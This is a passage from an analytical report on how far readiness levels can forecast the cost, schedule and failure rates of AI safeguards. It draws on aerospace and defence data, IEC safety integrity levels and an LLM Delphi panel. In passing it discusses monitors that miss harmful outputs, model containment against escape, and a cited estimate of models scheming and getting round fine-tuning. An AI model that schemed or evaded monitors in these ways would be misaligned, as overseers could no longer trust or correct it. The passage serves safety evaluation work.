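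| Criterion | Weights along the branch | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying why the policy leaves out certain risks | 50% × 40% × 25% | 5% |
| Halting development if the required safeguards are not achievable | 20% × 65% × 25% | 3.25% |
| A board committee that oversees decisions about risk | 50% × 20% × 25% | 2.5% |

These shares determine how much a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. Anthropic scored 50 per cent on halting development and 25 per cent on justifying exclusions. Dropping its commitment to halt development would have lowered its final score by 1.6 points, while raising its justification of exclusions from 25 to 75 per cent would have added 2.5. A policy with no commitment to pause could therefore have scored higher than the one Anthropic had. A new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2026 did move away from promising to pause unilaterally,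 but the scores cover the earlier version.

The published results already contain offsets of this kind, with Amazon's strong information security making up for its weak assurance processes. Amazon has the highest score for putting safeguards in place, 38 per cent against OpenAI's 37. Its score comes mostly from containment (here meaning security against theft or escape of the model), where it has 74 per cent and OpenAI has 40. Amazon scores lower than OpenAI, 10 per cent against 30, on assurance processes, which should show that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm.

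Amazon's lead also depends on the percentages assigned to the labels. Amazon has one "excellent" in this part of the assessment, and OpenAI has none. If "excellent" were worth 80 per cent instead of 90, it would still fall between "well addressed" and the top grade, but Amazon's score would drop to about 36 and OpenAI would be ahead.

The order at the top of the overall ranking is similarly easy to change, with Anthropic at 34 per cent and OpenAI at 33. Anthropic leads by 14 points on governance, and OpenAI leads by 7 on risk analysis and evaluation. With weights of 15 per cent for governance and 35 per cent for risk analysis, OpenAI would come first. Equal weights are a natural starting point, but they still assume that the two areas matter equally. Larger gaps depend less on the weights. Cohere came last with 8 per cent and scored below both leaders in all four areas, so no reweighting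 of those areas could put it ahead of either.

In a few places the team takes the higher of two scores instead of averaging them. For instance, in scoring containment, strong outside verification can replace the score for the company's own account of its measures. This treats the two as alternative ways of providing the same assurance. The rule did not change any containment scores, because no company scored higher for outside verification.

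Replacing the whole calculation with a minimum would not help. All twelve companies would get 0, because each scored 0 on at least one criterion. For example, none of them sets a fully quantitative limit on the risk it will accept.

Because Stelling and colleagues publish every individual score, readers can use thresholds and counts instead. Four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) score 50 per cent for committing to halt development when safeguards fall short, and no company scores higher. A regulator who considers this commitment essential could set a minimum grade for it, and high scores elsewhere could not then make up for falling below that minimum.

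## Converting levels into numbers for cost, schedule and development risk

Readiness levels have no fixed distance between them, but development time and cost have units. Researchers can therefore measure how long past technologies took to get from level 4 to level 5, or how far projects that started at level 3 overran their budgets. If the results are consistent enough, a manager could use a technology's level to forecast delay or cost.

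In *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) sorted TRL-based cost and schedule forecasts by their assumptions. Each assumption in the table builds on the ones above it.

| Assumption | What it permits | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies pass through the levels in order | Expecting fewer surprises at a higher level | Good for hardware |
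| Each step has its own distribution of times or costs | Estimating the typical time or cost of a step | Fair, from small or imprecise datasets |
| The steps of one technology are related | Using its early progress to forecast its later progress | Weak, and only for the early steps |
| The level number measures maturity and risk | Putting the number into a formula | Partial and disputed |

### The NASA and Army data

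El-Khoury and Kenley used two datasets, neither about AI safety. The first covers 19 aeronautical technologies, from runway grooves to the tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors tilt to switch between vertical and forward flight. Peisen and colleagues compiled it in 1999 by asking NASA staff how many years each step had taken. They smoothed some figures because people couldn't remember the exact times. Twelve technologies have times for every step up to level 9, and the other seven only up to level 6.

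The second dataset covers 582 technologies that the US Army commissioned between 2005 and 2009. El-Khoury and Kenley read the dates from charts in Army briefings, with errors of up to half a year. These were planned dates, and defence projects often miss theirs. Most technologies contributed only one or two steps, usually between levels 3 and 6.

### Levels in order

The weakest assumption is that every technology must go through every level and none may move back. Under this assumption, a technology at level 6 has three steps left in which something could go wrong, while one at level 2 has seven.

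This reasoning underlies GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), the congressional audit that recommended TRLs to the Department of Defense. The auditors asked managers at six companies and five weapons programmes to rate how ready 23 technologies had been when they entered product development. The auditors had cost and schedule results for four of the products.

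| Product | Levels of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's new Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

GAO recommended that the department wait until key technologies reached a level equivalent to TRL 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. Most of the companies waited until level 8.

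The table overstates how well levels predict trouble. GAO picked the companies because they were known for fast, successful development, and managers rated the technologies after seeing how most of them turned out. Changes in funding and scope also delayed the Comanche. A comparison within the Comanche programme is more convincing. Its engine and rotor, at level 5, caused fewer problems than its avionics and infrared sensor, at level 3.

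El-Khoury and Kenley tested the advice on the NASA data. For each level, they calculated the standard deviation of the time remaining until level 9, which measures how much that time varied between technologies. It stayed above 10 years until level 5 and fell to 5.6 years at level 6. They took this as support for GAO's view that risk is much lower from level 7.

However, most of the drop comes from the tiltrotor, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Recalculating the figures from the published step times, with and without it, gives these results:

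| Level reached | Spread of remaining time, all 12 technologies | Spread without the tiltrotor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 5 | 10.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 7 | 4.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 8 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |

Without the tiltrotor, the spread still shrinks as the level rises, as expected when fewer steps remain, but there is no sudden drop at level 6 or 7. The data support maturing a technology before relying on it, but they don't show a level at which the risk suddenly becomes low.

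The Pentagon has often ignored the advice. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered a fast-track scheme with immature technologies, some of them below level 3, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, recommended that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

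Even this weakest assumption is doubtful for AI safeguards, because a change to the guarded system can send a safeguard back to a lower level, as with the output monitor. The time a safeguard needs to reach level 9 therefore depends partly on how often developers make such changes, a factor with no equivalent in aeronautical data.

### A typical time for each step

If each step has its own distribution of times, a planner can look up how long that step usually takes, but the answer depends on which average the planner uses. In the NASA figures for the step from level 5 to level 6, the mean of the 19 times is about 2.5 years but the median is 1 year, because the tiltrotor's 22 years raises the mean.

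El-Khoury and Kenley recommend the median, with a range calculated by the bootstrap. A computer draws 19 durations at random from the 19 in the dataset, allowing repeats, and records their median. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the recorded medians form the range. An older method uses the fifth and fifteenth shortest of the 19 durations as the ends of the range, which gives 0.5 to 2 years for this step.

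That range is for the median of many technologies. A planner with only one technology faces much more uncertainty, since one of the 19 took 6 years and another took 22.

To check that the steps are distinct, El-Khoury used the Army data to compare the time for a single step with the time for that step and its neighbour together. For example, if going from level 3 to 4 took about as long as going from 3 to 5, level 4 would add no information about time. Because plans vary less than real projects, he added random variation based on past defence projects. All eight comparisons showed a difference, with p-values below 0.0001.

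This result shows only that each step takes a noticeable amount of time. Two neighbouring steps could still take equally long, and the result does not show how accurately anyone can forecast a particular step. With planned dates, the differences may partly reflect how Army planners like to space their milestones.

Transition times from one field would be more useful if they also applied in others. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, compared the NASA times with those of Energy Department projects to stabilise nuclear materials, and concluded that they were very similar. But the nuclear projects had used a different maturity scale, so Crépin and colleagues tried 33 ways of converting it to TRLs and judged them by how well the resulting times matched NASA's. This method almost guaranteed some similarity. They also tested only transitions between levels 5 and 7.

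A larger application comes from the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, assembled records for about 400 warhead components. To forecast how long a component at level 4 will take to reach level 8, they add the mean times (m) of the four steps and combine the standard deviations (s):

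mean = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄

standard deviation = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

If each of four steps takes a year on average with a standard deviation of a year, the forecast is four years with a standard deviation of two. This standard deviation assumes that the steps are independent. If a component that was slow at one step was always equally slow at the others, the standard deviation would be four years.

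Metcalf and colleagues also use normal distributions, which are symmetrical, whereas the NASA times include a few extremely long delays. A warhead can't be finished until its slowest component is ready, so a programme might deliver 80 per cent of its components on time and still be years late because of one long delay.

### Early progress as a guide to later progress

If technologies that are slow in early steps tend to be slow in later ones, the step times are not independent, and a manager can use a project's own record to make a better estimate than the typical time. El-Khoury and Kenley calculated the correlations between the NASA step times, after taking logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the log times of two steps rise together along a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

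| Pair of steps | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2, and 2 to 3 | 0.66 |
| 2 to 3, and 3 to 4 | 0.91 |
| 3 to 4, and 4 to 5 | 0.64 |
| 4 to 5, and 5 to 6 | 0.49 |
| 5 to 6, and 6 to 7 | 0.33 |
| 6 to 7, and 7 to 8 | −0.09 |

A technology that moved quickly through the first few levels usually kept moving quickly until about level 5, but its early speed was a poor predictor of its speed after level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because technologies then pass from a research laboratory to the people building an operational system.

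They describe the late steps as unrelated to the early ones, but their table shows a correlation of −0.61 between the first step and the last. Taken literally, this means that technologies that started quickly tended to finish slowly. With 12 technologies and 28 pairs of steps, a correlation that large could easily be due to chance, and so could some of the others.

El-Khoury tested ten forecasting methods against simply using a mean or median. The best was a regression that predicts each remaining step from the steps already completed, with limits on how extreme a prediction can be. It cut the median of a combined error score from 13.2 to 11.2, or about 15 per cent. Most methods beat the simple forecasts at the early steps, but all did worse at the late ones.

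El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that the winning method may have done best on this dataset by chance, and they advise using the median until someone has tested the method on more data. Even if the 15 per cent gain is real, it is small for a method that requires a much stronger assumption.

### Calibrating the level numbers

The strongest assumption treats the level as a quantity. A cost model might, for example, use this formula:

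overrun = a + b × level

A linear regression that uses the level as a number assumes that every step changes the expected overrun by the same amount, b. Nothing in the level definitions supports this assumption. El-Khoury and Kenley's simplest remedy is to treat the levels as categories, so that the regression estimates each level's overrun separately. This requires no assumption about the distances between levels, but it does require enough past projects at every level.

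Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, tried to supply the missing distances. Experts compared the levels in pairs and judged how much more mature one was than the other. A procedure called the analytic hierarchy process combined the 36 comparisons into one number per level, scaled so that level 9 came out at 9. Conrow then fitted a curve:

calibrated level = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

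| TRL | Calculation | Calibrated level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.346 + 0.012 × 27 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.346 + 0.012 × 216 | 2.94 |
| 9 | 0.346 + 0.012 × 729 | 9.09 |

The calibrated value for level 9 is slightly above 9 because the curve is an approximation. On the calibrated scale, the distance from level 6 to level 9 is about 2.7 times the distance from level 3 to level 6. The ordinary level numbers differ from the calibrated ones by 166 per cent on average.

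Using Conrow's scale instead of the level numbers themselves can greatly change a result. Mankins proposed an index of remaining work that multiplies the number of levels a technology still has to advance by ratings of its difficulty and importance. In this index, moving from level 3 to 5 and moving from level 6 to 8 both count as two levels. On Conrow's scale, the second move is about three times as large as the first.

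The curve accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the experts' combined judgements (R² = 0.997), but that doesn't make the judgements correct. El-Khoury and Kenley question what an expert could mean by saying that level 9 is 2.5 times more mature than level 6. Maturity has no unit, so no measurement could show that the right answer was 2 or 4. They would instead ask experts to estimate something measurable, such as the odds of meeting a schedule.

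Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, made the same criticism. They replaced the experts' opinions with the number of years that seven of the NASA technologies had each taken to reach each level up to 6, then applied the same procedure. The distances between levels varied greatly across technologies. For a fibre seal, the number for level 6 was nearly four times the number for level 3, but for "Direct To" it was only about twice as large. A single set of calibrated numbers would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two technologies.

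Their method also needed a time for level 1, which nobody had recorded, so they assumed one year for each of the seven technologies. One of these, a thermal barrier, took only 1.9 years to go from level 1 to level 6, so the assumed year makes up about a third of its total time.

Calibrated numbers are also easy to misread. The values represent total time since the start, including the assumed year, not the length of each step. The thermal barrier has a value of 0.12 at level 2 and 0.24 at level 6, from which Fahimian and Behdinan conclude that its step from level 5 to 6 took twice as long as its step from level 1 to 2. In their own data, the later step took half as long, 0.2 years against 0.4.

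In *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) calibrated the scale with development costs from NASA missions, including instruments on a Mars rover. They matched the projects' formal reviews to approximate TRL steps. Their cost curve is S-shaped, rising most steeply between levels 6 and 8 and then flattening, whereas Conrow's curve keeps getting steeper up to level 9. The cost curve agrees better with Mankins's judgement that spending peaks at level 8 and falls for the last step.

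The two curves can differ because they describe different things. An engineer can use the cost curve to estimate the remaining cost of a space instrument, since the distances between its levels represent spending. It would not help estimate delay or the chance of failure. Jackson and colleagues also note that the size of the steps can vary between technologies.

### How well levels predict overruns

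In several published models, levels seem to predict cost and delay extremely well, with R² values of around 0.9 or higher. El-Khoury and Kenley report that Conrow recalculated some of these values and got much lower ones. Using data from Lee and Thomas on NASA programmes, he found that TRLs accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation in schedule changes. When he repeated calculations by Dubos and colleagues on spacecraft delays, he got R² values of 0.52 and 0.02.

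The last two figures are adjusted R² values, which correct for the fact that a flexible curve can pass close to a few points by luck:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of terms in the curve, not counting the constant. With six points and three terms, an R² of 0.9 becomes 0.75. With 100 points, it would be almost 0.9.

Fahimian and Behdinan attribute the poor fit (0.26) to uncalibrated levels. The models do average the levels of a programme's components, weighted by cost, which is unsound because the levels are ranks. But the fit might also be poor because delays depend mostly on other things, such as funding, in which case calibration would not improve it.

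El-Khoury and Kenley still conclude that levels correlate usefully with cost and schedule, though they admit they lacked the data to confirm this in every case. Their practical advice is partly inconsistent, because they tell modellers never to average TRLs but offer as an alternative the System Readiness Level, which also averages them.

Converting levels into numbers is easier to justify when the probability of an overrun is separated from its size. A project that starts with immature technology is more likely to overrun, but its level gives little information about whether the overrun will be $1 million or $1 billion, which depends largely on the size of the project. Analysts should therefore use levels to predict whether costs will grow, and use other evidence to estimate by how much.

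### The Air Force study

Even the direction of the relationship is uncertain for cost. *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021) studied research programmes at the US Air Force's laboratories. Programmes at level 6 or 7 were more likely than others to have cost growth above the sample's average of 68 per cent, though programmes whose last reported level was at least 6 were less likely to run late.

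Ritschel and colleagues suggest that sponsors put more money into a technology as it matures and that demonstrations bring unexpected problems. If so, some of the cost growth could be a sign of success. A laboratory might double the budget of a promising sensor because it worked in early trials, and the sensor would appear in the data as a mature technology with a large overrun.

The statistical evidence is thin. Only 43 of the original 165 programmes had usable data, and only five of those were at level 6 or 7. Ritschel and colleagues ran 77 tests involving readiness levels and counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.10. About eight tests would be significant by chance even if levels had no effect. Twelve were significant, and the team rejected seven because the groups were too small.

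The finding on above-average cost growth has the same defect as the seven rejected results. The test requires an expected count of at least five in each cell of a table. If five programmes are divided between high and low cost growth, the two expected counts add up to five, so both are below the minimum. The finding is best treated as a reason to doubt simple claims about cost, not as proof that maturity is expensive.

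The evidence on delay is more consistent. In a 2015 study of larger weapons programmes, cited by Ritschel and colleagues, Katz and colleagues found that programmes at level 7 or above when full development began were less likely to fall behind schedule. The study found no relationship between levels and changes in cost.

### Counting abandoned projects

All 19 technologies in the NASA dataset reached level 6 or level 9. Projects that NASA abandoned at level 3 or 4 are missing, so the dataset can't show how likely a technology is to be finished. This survivor bias makes progress look more certain and faster than it is.

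Suppose 20 laboratories each start work on a monitor at level 4. Ten reach level 7, seven of them within two years, and the other ten give up. A dataset of completed projects would suggest a 70 per cent chance of reaching level 7 within two years (seven of ten), but the true figure for a laboratory starting out was 35 per cent (seven of 20).

Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their warhead data. Components that have already reached level 7 or 8 tend to be the easier ones, and the data exclude components that caused long delays. The Air Force study left out 48 programmes that had spent less than 92.5 per cent of their contract value, which may have removed some that ended early. To avoid these problems, researchers have to start with every project that entered a given level and follow them all, including those that stop. They also have to include projects still in progress,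 recording the time each has taken so far as a minimum.

Even complete records could mislead if projects rated maturity differently. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the programme office for a new Army missile rated some critical technologies as less mature than the contractors had. Officials thought the contractors might be using a looser definition of maturity. If half the projects in a dataset used the contractors' definition and half used the office's, differences in rating would look like differences in development speed.

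Metcalf and colleagues ran into another problem when they tried to forecast schedules from manufacturing readiness levels, a separate scale for whether industry can produce a component. Some components with high levels kept having production problems. Factories often raised the level when the programme reached a milestone, whether or not they could make the part, and levels assigned this way can't be used to predict the schedule.

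### Delay, overrun and failure in use

With good records, researchers could estimate the probability that a technology will reach a given level by a given date, or that its project will exceed its budget. These estimates would help a laboratory decide whether a new containment measure will be ready before its next model. However, they describe only the development project, and a project that finishes on time and within budget can still produce a technology that fails.

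For example, GAO recorded no cost growth or delay for the Hughes satellite, whose solar cells were at level 6. Fahimian and Behdinan, citing Conrow, report that the solar arrays lost power in orbit after launches between 1999 and 2001. Insurance claims for six spacecraft came to $1.04 billion. A monitor could likewise be finished on time and within budget but still miss half of the attacks it was meant to catch.

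The datasets in these studies come from aerospace, defence and nuclear work, and it is unclear from the studies whether a similar one exists for AI safety techniques. A useful one would have to include the dates when each technique reached and lost each level, the rules assessors used, the version of the guarded system and every abandoned project. It could be used to forecast when a safeguard would be ready, but not how often it would fail, which would require a separate record of its performance against attacks and in use.

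## Estimating the chance that a safeguard fails from its level

To estimate how often a safeguard will fail, an analyst first has to define what counts as an opportunity to fail. "The monitor has a 5 per cent chance of failing" could mean that it misses one dangerous command in 20, or that it has a 5 per cent chance of missing at least one this year. For a monitor that faces thousands of dangerous commands a year, the second claim is far stronger.

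### The probability to estimate

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems use a measure called the probability of failure on demand. A demand is any event that a safeguard must respond to, such as a dangerous rise in pressure. For the output monitor in the earlier worked example, each harmful draft answer is a demand, and the monitor fails if the answer reaches the customer.

The probability that a safeguard fails also depends on the threat and the period. In its last trial before the company replaced the assistant, that monitor missed 28 of 400 harmful answers, or 7 per cent. Like a readiness level, this miss rate applies only to the kind of attacker and the versions of the monitor and assistant tested.

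If every demand has the same probability of failure, p, and the demands are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n demands is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A safeguard that fails on 1 per cent of demands and faces 50 demands a year has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in that year. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, multiply the failure probability by the demand rate to get the expected frequency of hazardous events, which here is one every two years.

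Hardware adds a complication because a valve can seize up without anyone noticing until the next test. Engineers therefore average the probability over the interval between tests, τ:

average probability = (1 / τ) × ∫₀^τ p(t) dt

If the chance that the valve has seized up rises steadily from 0 just after one test to 2 per cent just before the next, the average is 1 per cent. Testing twice as often would halve that average. An AI monitor can also stop working unnoticed, for example when a software update breaks the link that carries its alerts. Sending the monitor a fake dangerous command every day would reveal the broken link, but not whether the monitor could catch a well-disguised command.

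### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. It ranks safety functions on four safety integrity levels (SILs) and gives each level a range of failure probabilities. The ranges below follow Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), and the risk reductions come from IEC (2022).

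| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that face at most one demand a year. Functions that face more demands, or that work continuously, have a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead.

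These levels are assigned from a probability of failure that has already been worked out. In IEC's example, an accident would kill one person about every 10 years if there were no safety function. A function that reduced the risk by a factor of 80 would make that one death in 800 years. Its probability of failure on demand would be 1/80, or 0.0125, which puts it in SIL 1. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) recommends levels for standard equipment in the same way. Its engineers used reliability data from the industry to estimate the failure probability that each function could achieve, then looked up the level.

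A TRL doesn't correspond to a particular probability of failure, because assessors judge each technology against its own performance requirement. Conrow's calibrated values don't give that probability either, since they represent experts' opinions of maturity.

Each step up the SIL scale divides the permitted failure probability by ten, but averaging the labels would still be a mistake. If a SIL 1 function fails on 5 per cent of demands and a SIL 3 function fails on 0.05 per cent, their average failure probability is about 2.5 per cent. That is in the SIL 1 band, although the labels average to SIL 2.

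The output monitor's 7 per cent miss rate would also be in the SIL 1 band if harmful answers were rare. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, classes functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less as "sub-SIL". The monitor became sub-SIL when the new assistant raised its miss rate to 30 per cent. In a busy service, even the original monitor would be far outside the scale. If customers obtained 100 harmful drafts a day, it would miss about seven, whereas SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years.

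### The same levels applied to software

The link between label and number is much weaker for software. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* presents the bands as targets for random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A software fault is systematic, meaning it causes a failure whenever the same conditions arise. For software, the standard recommends development techniques for each level, such as formal specification and particular kinds of testing.

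Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, calls it an abuse of the standard to claim the failure rate for SIL 2 on the strength of having used the techniques for SIL 2, because no technical basis connects the techniques with the rate. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, writes that standards derive the levels in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily.

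Bishop checked the connection on a real program of about 200,000 lines, whose developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1. The check used a worst-case formula for software in which engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure:

failure rate ≤ N / (e × T)

Here N is the number of faults that remain, T is the hours of testing and e is about 2.718. Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. With 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives an average of at least 2,880 hours between dangerous failures if one fault remained, or 1,440 if two did. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The program then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which suggests that the formula is pessimistic, but even Bishop's most favourable estimate was only 14,000 hours. The program was still safe enough for its purpose because other measures limited the harm from its failures.

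Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, looked at the opposite end of the scale. Railway signalling at SIL 4 should have no more than 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures an hour. Short found records of about 710 million hours of operation with no accidents caused by such failures. Railways rarely publish unsafe failures that cause no accident, so he estimated their number. He assumed that one accident had occurred, and used British records of trains passing red signals to suggest between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures for every accident.

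The result was 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures an hour, at least ten times the limit. Short attributes much of the gap to missing data on equipment in service. Assuming an accident that never happened also raises the estimate. The signalling may well meet its target, but after about three decades of use the public records were not enough to confirm it.

AI safeguards are mostly software and have no comparable record, so an analyst who starts with a readiness level still has to estimate the chance of failure by looking up similar safeguards, asking experts or running tests.

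### Past safeguards at the same level

Suppose a laboratory reviews 20 safeguards that were at level 6 when they entered service, and finds that four failed the first time a capable attacker tried to defeat them. The estimated probability that a level 6 safeguard fails the first such attack is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 44 per cent.

That interval accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. The estimate also assumes that the new safeguard resembles the 20 old ones, that assessors rated all the safeguards by the same rules, and that the safeguards faced similar attackers. As with development times, the record has to include the failures.

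Even a fair record of this size is too small to distinguish neighbouring levels. If two of 20 safeguards at level 7 had failed, the estimate for that level would be 10 per cent, with an interval from about 1 to 32 per cent, so the difference from level 6 could easily be due to chance. The laboratory would need records of about 250 safeguards at level 6 to narrow the interval for that level to five percentage points either side of 20 per cent.

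The average also doesn't show how much the safeguards differ. Perhaps each of the 20 had a one-in-five chance of failing against any given attack, or perhaps four would always fail and 16 never would. Attacking each safeguard once can't distinguish these cases. In the first case, a single test of a new safeguard would reveal very little, while in the second it would show which kind it was.

### Asking experts, or language models

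Where there is no record, an analyst can ask experts for a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this with language models as the experts. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They studied a safety case based on the claim that an AI model isn't capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk.

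They used the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 40 roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst divided among them. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after the fifth round. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

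Barrett and colleagues first tried the method on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all dated after the model's training data ended. Although the website's human forecasters had access to later news, the panel was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

However, the panel's forecasts were also less extreme, and good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, a forecaster who answered "40 per cent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones would happen.

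The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the safety case would turn out to be justified.

| Doubt | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown | 67% |
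| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% |
| Enhancements to the model are hard to see | 62% |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% |

The standard deviation of each estimate over ten repetitions was 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency in the method's favour, but 50 copies of one model can easily share the same mistakes, like the Claude judges in AgentStripes. Seven of the eight estimates are also too close together to help much in ranking the doubts. The low figure for scheming came from a model whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on deception that survives safety training.

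To get from these figures to the probability that a safeguard fails, an analyst would also have to judge how much difference each doubt makes. Suppose a monitor would miss 5 per cent of attacks if the doubt about monitoring were unfounded and 40 per cent if it were justified. With a 71 per cent chance that the doubt is justified, the overall miss rate would be about 30 per cent (0.29 × 5 + 0.71 × 40). The analyst would have to guess the 5 and 40 per cent figures too.

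Safety cases can also require more precision than such a panel can give. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to be true. Treating the components as independent, they found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. With 99 per cent in each, confidence in the fragment would be about 93 per cent. An estimate that varies by several points between runs is too imprecise to separate 99.3 per cent from 99.

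Many professionals share these doubts. In a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence estimates and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues still recommend attempting such estimates, mainly because doing so exposes weak points in the argument.

### Direct tests

Testers can also measure failures directly. Suppose they run 300 independent attacks on a safeguard and it stops them all. If its failure probability were 1 per cent, the chance of it stopping all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below about 1 per cent.

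If a safeguard passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its chance of failure is about 3/n, with about 95 per cent confidence. Short's method treats zero accidents as one, which in effect gives a limit of 1/n with only about 63 per cent confidence. To show that a safeguard fails on less than 0.1 per cent of demands, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, testers would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. For 0.01 per cent, they would need about 30,000. Testers can run this many automated attacks on software much faster than they can test rockets or oil wells.

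Testing a safeguard with 300 rewordings of the same trick is closer to running one test than 300, so the test attacks have to differ substantially from each other. They also have to represent the attacks the safeguard will face. Tests based on a specification will leave out any threat that the specification omits. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which mistakes in the specification were the primary cause of 44 per cent of failures.

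If the safeguard fails once and engineers repair it, the testers can't delete the failure and keep the 299 successes, because the repaired safeguard needs its own series of tests.

### Using the level as a starting point

A laboratory often has some test results but too few to settle the matter. Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine them with the level. The analyst first expresses what the level suggests about the failure probability as a prior distribution, and then updates it with the test results. A common choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works roughly as if the analyst had already seen a failures and b successes. After k failures in n tests, the estimated failure probability is:

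(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose the analyst thinks safeguards at level 7 fail on about 10 per cent of attacks and chooses Beta(1, 9). The analyst has no idea how often safeguards at level 3 fail, so chooses Beta(1, 1) for them, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and has a mean of 0.50.

| Test results | Estimate starting from level 7 | Estimate starting from level 3 |
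|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 0 failures in 5 tests | 0.067 | 0.143 |
| 2 failures in 50 tests | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 20 failures in 500 tests | 0.041 | 0.042 |

The level determines the whole estimate when there are no tests, but makes very little difference after 50. Nobody has checked whether the level predicts failure when data are so scarce. The definition of level 7 does not imply a figure of 10 per cent, so the first row contains only the analyst's opinion.

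How much weight to give the prior is also a matter of opinion. Beta(4, 16) and Beta(1, 4) both have a mean of 20 per cent, which matches the invented record of 20 safeguards. After two failures in 50 tests, Beta(4, 16) gives an estimate of 8.6 per cent and Beta(1, 4) gives 5.5 per cent. Beta(4, 16) treats one attack on each of 20 other safeguards as if it were 20 attacks on this one, which makes sense only if safeguards at the same level are nearly identical.

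The test results also have to be new. An assessor may have put a safeguard at level 7 because it did well in 50 staged attacks. An analyst who sets the prior from the level and then adds the same 50 results has counted them twice. A formula that Barrett and colleagues take from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby shows why this is wrong:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

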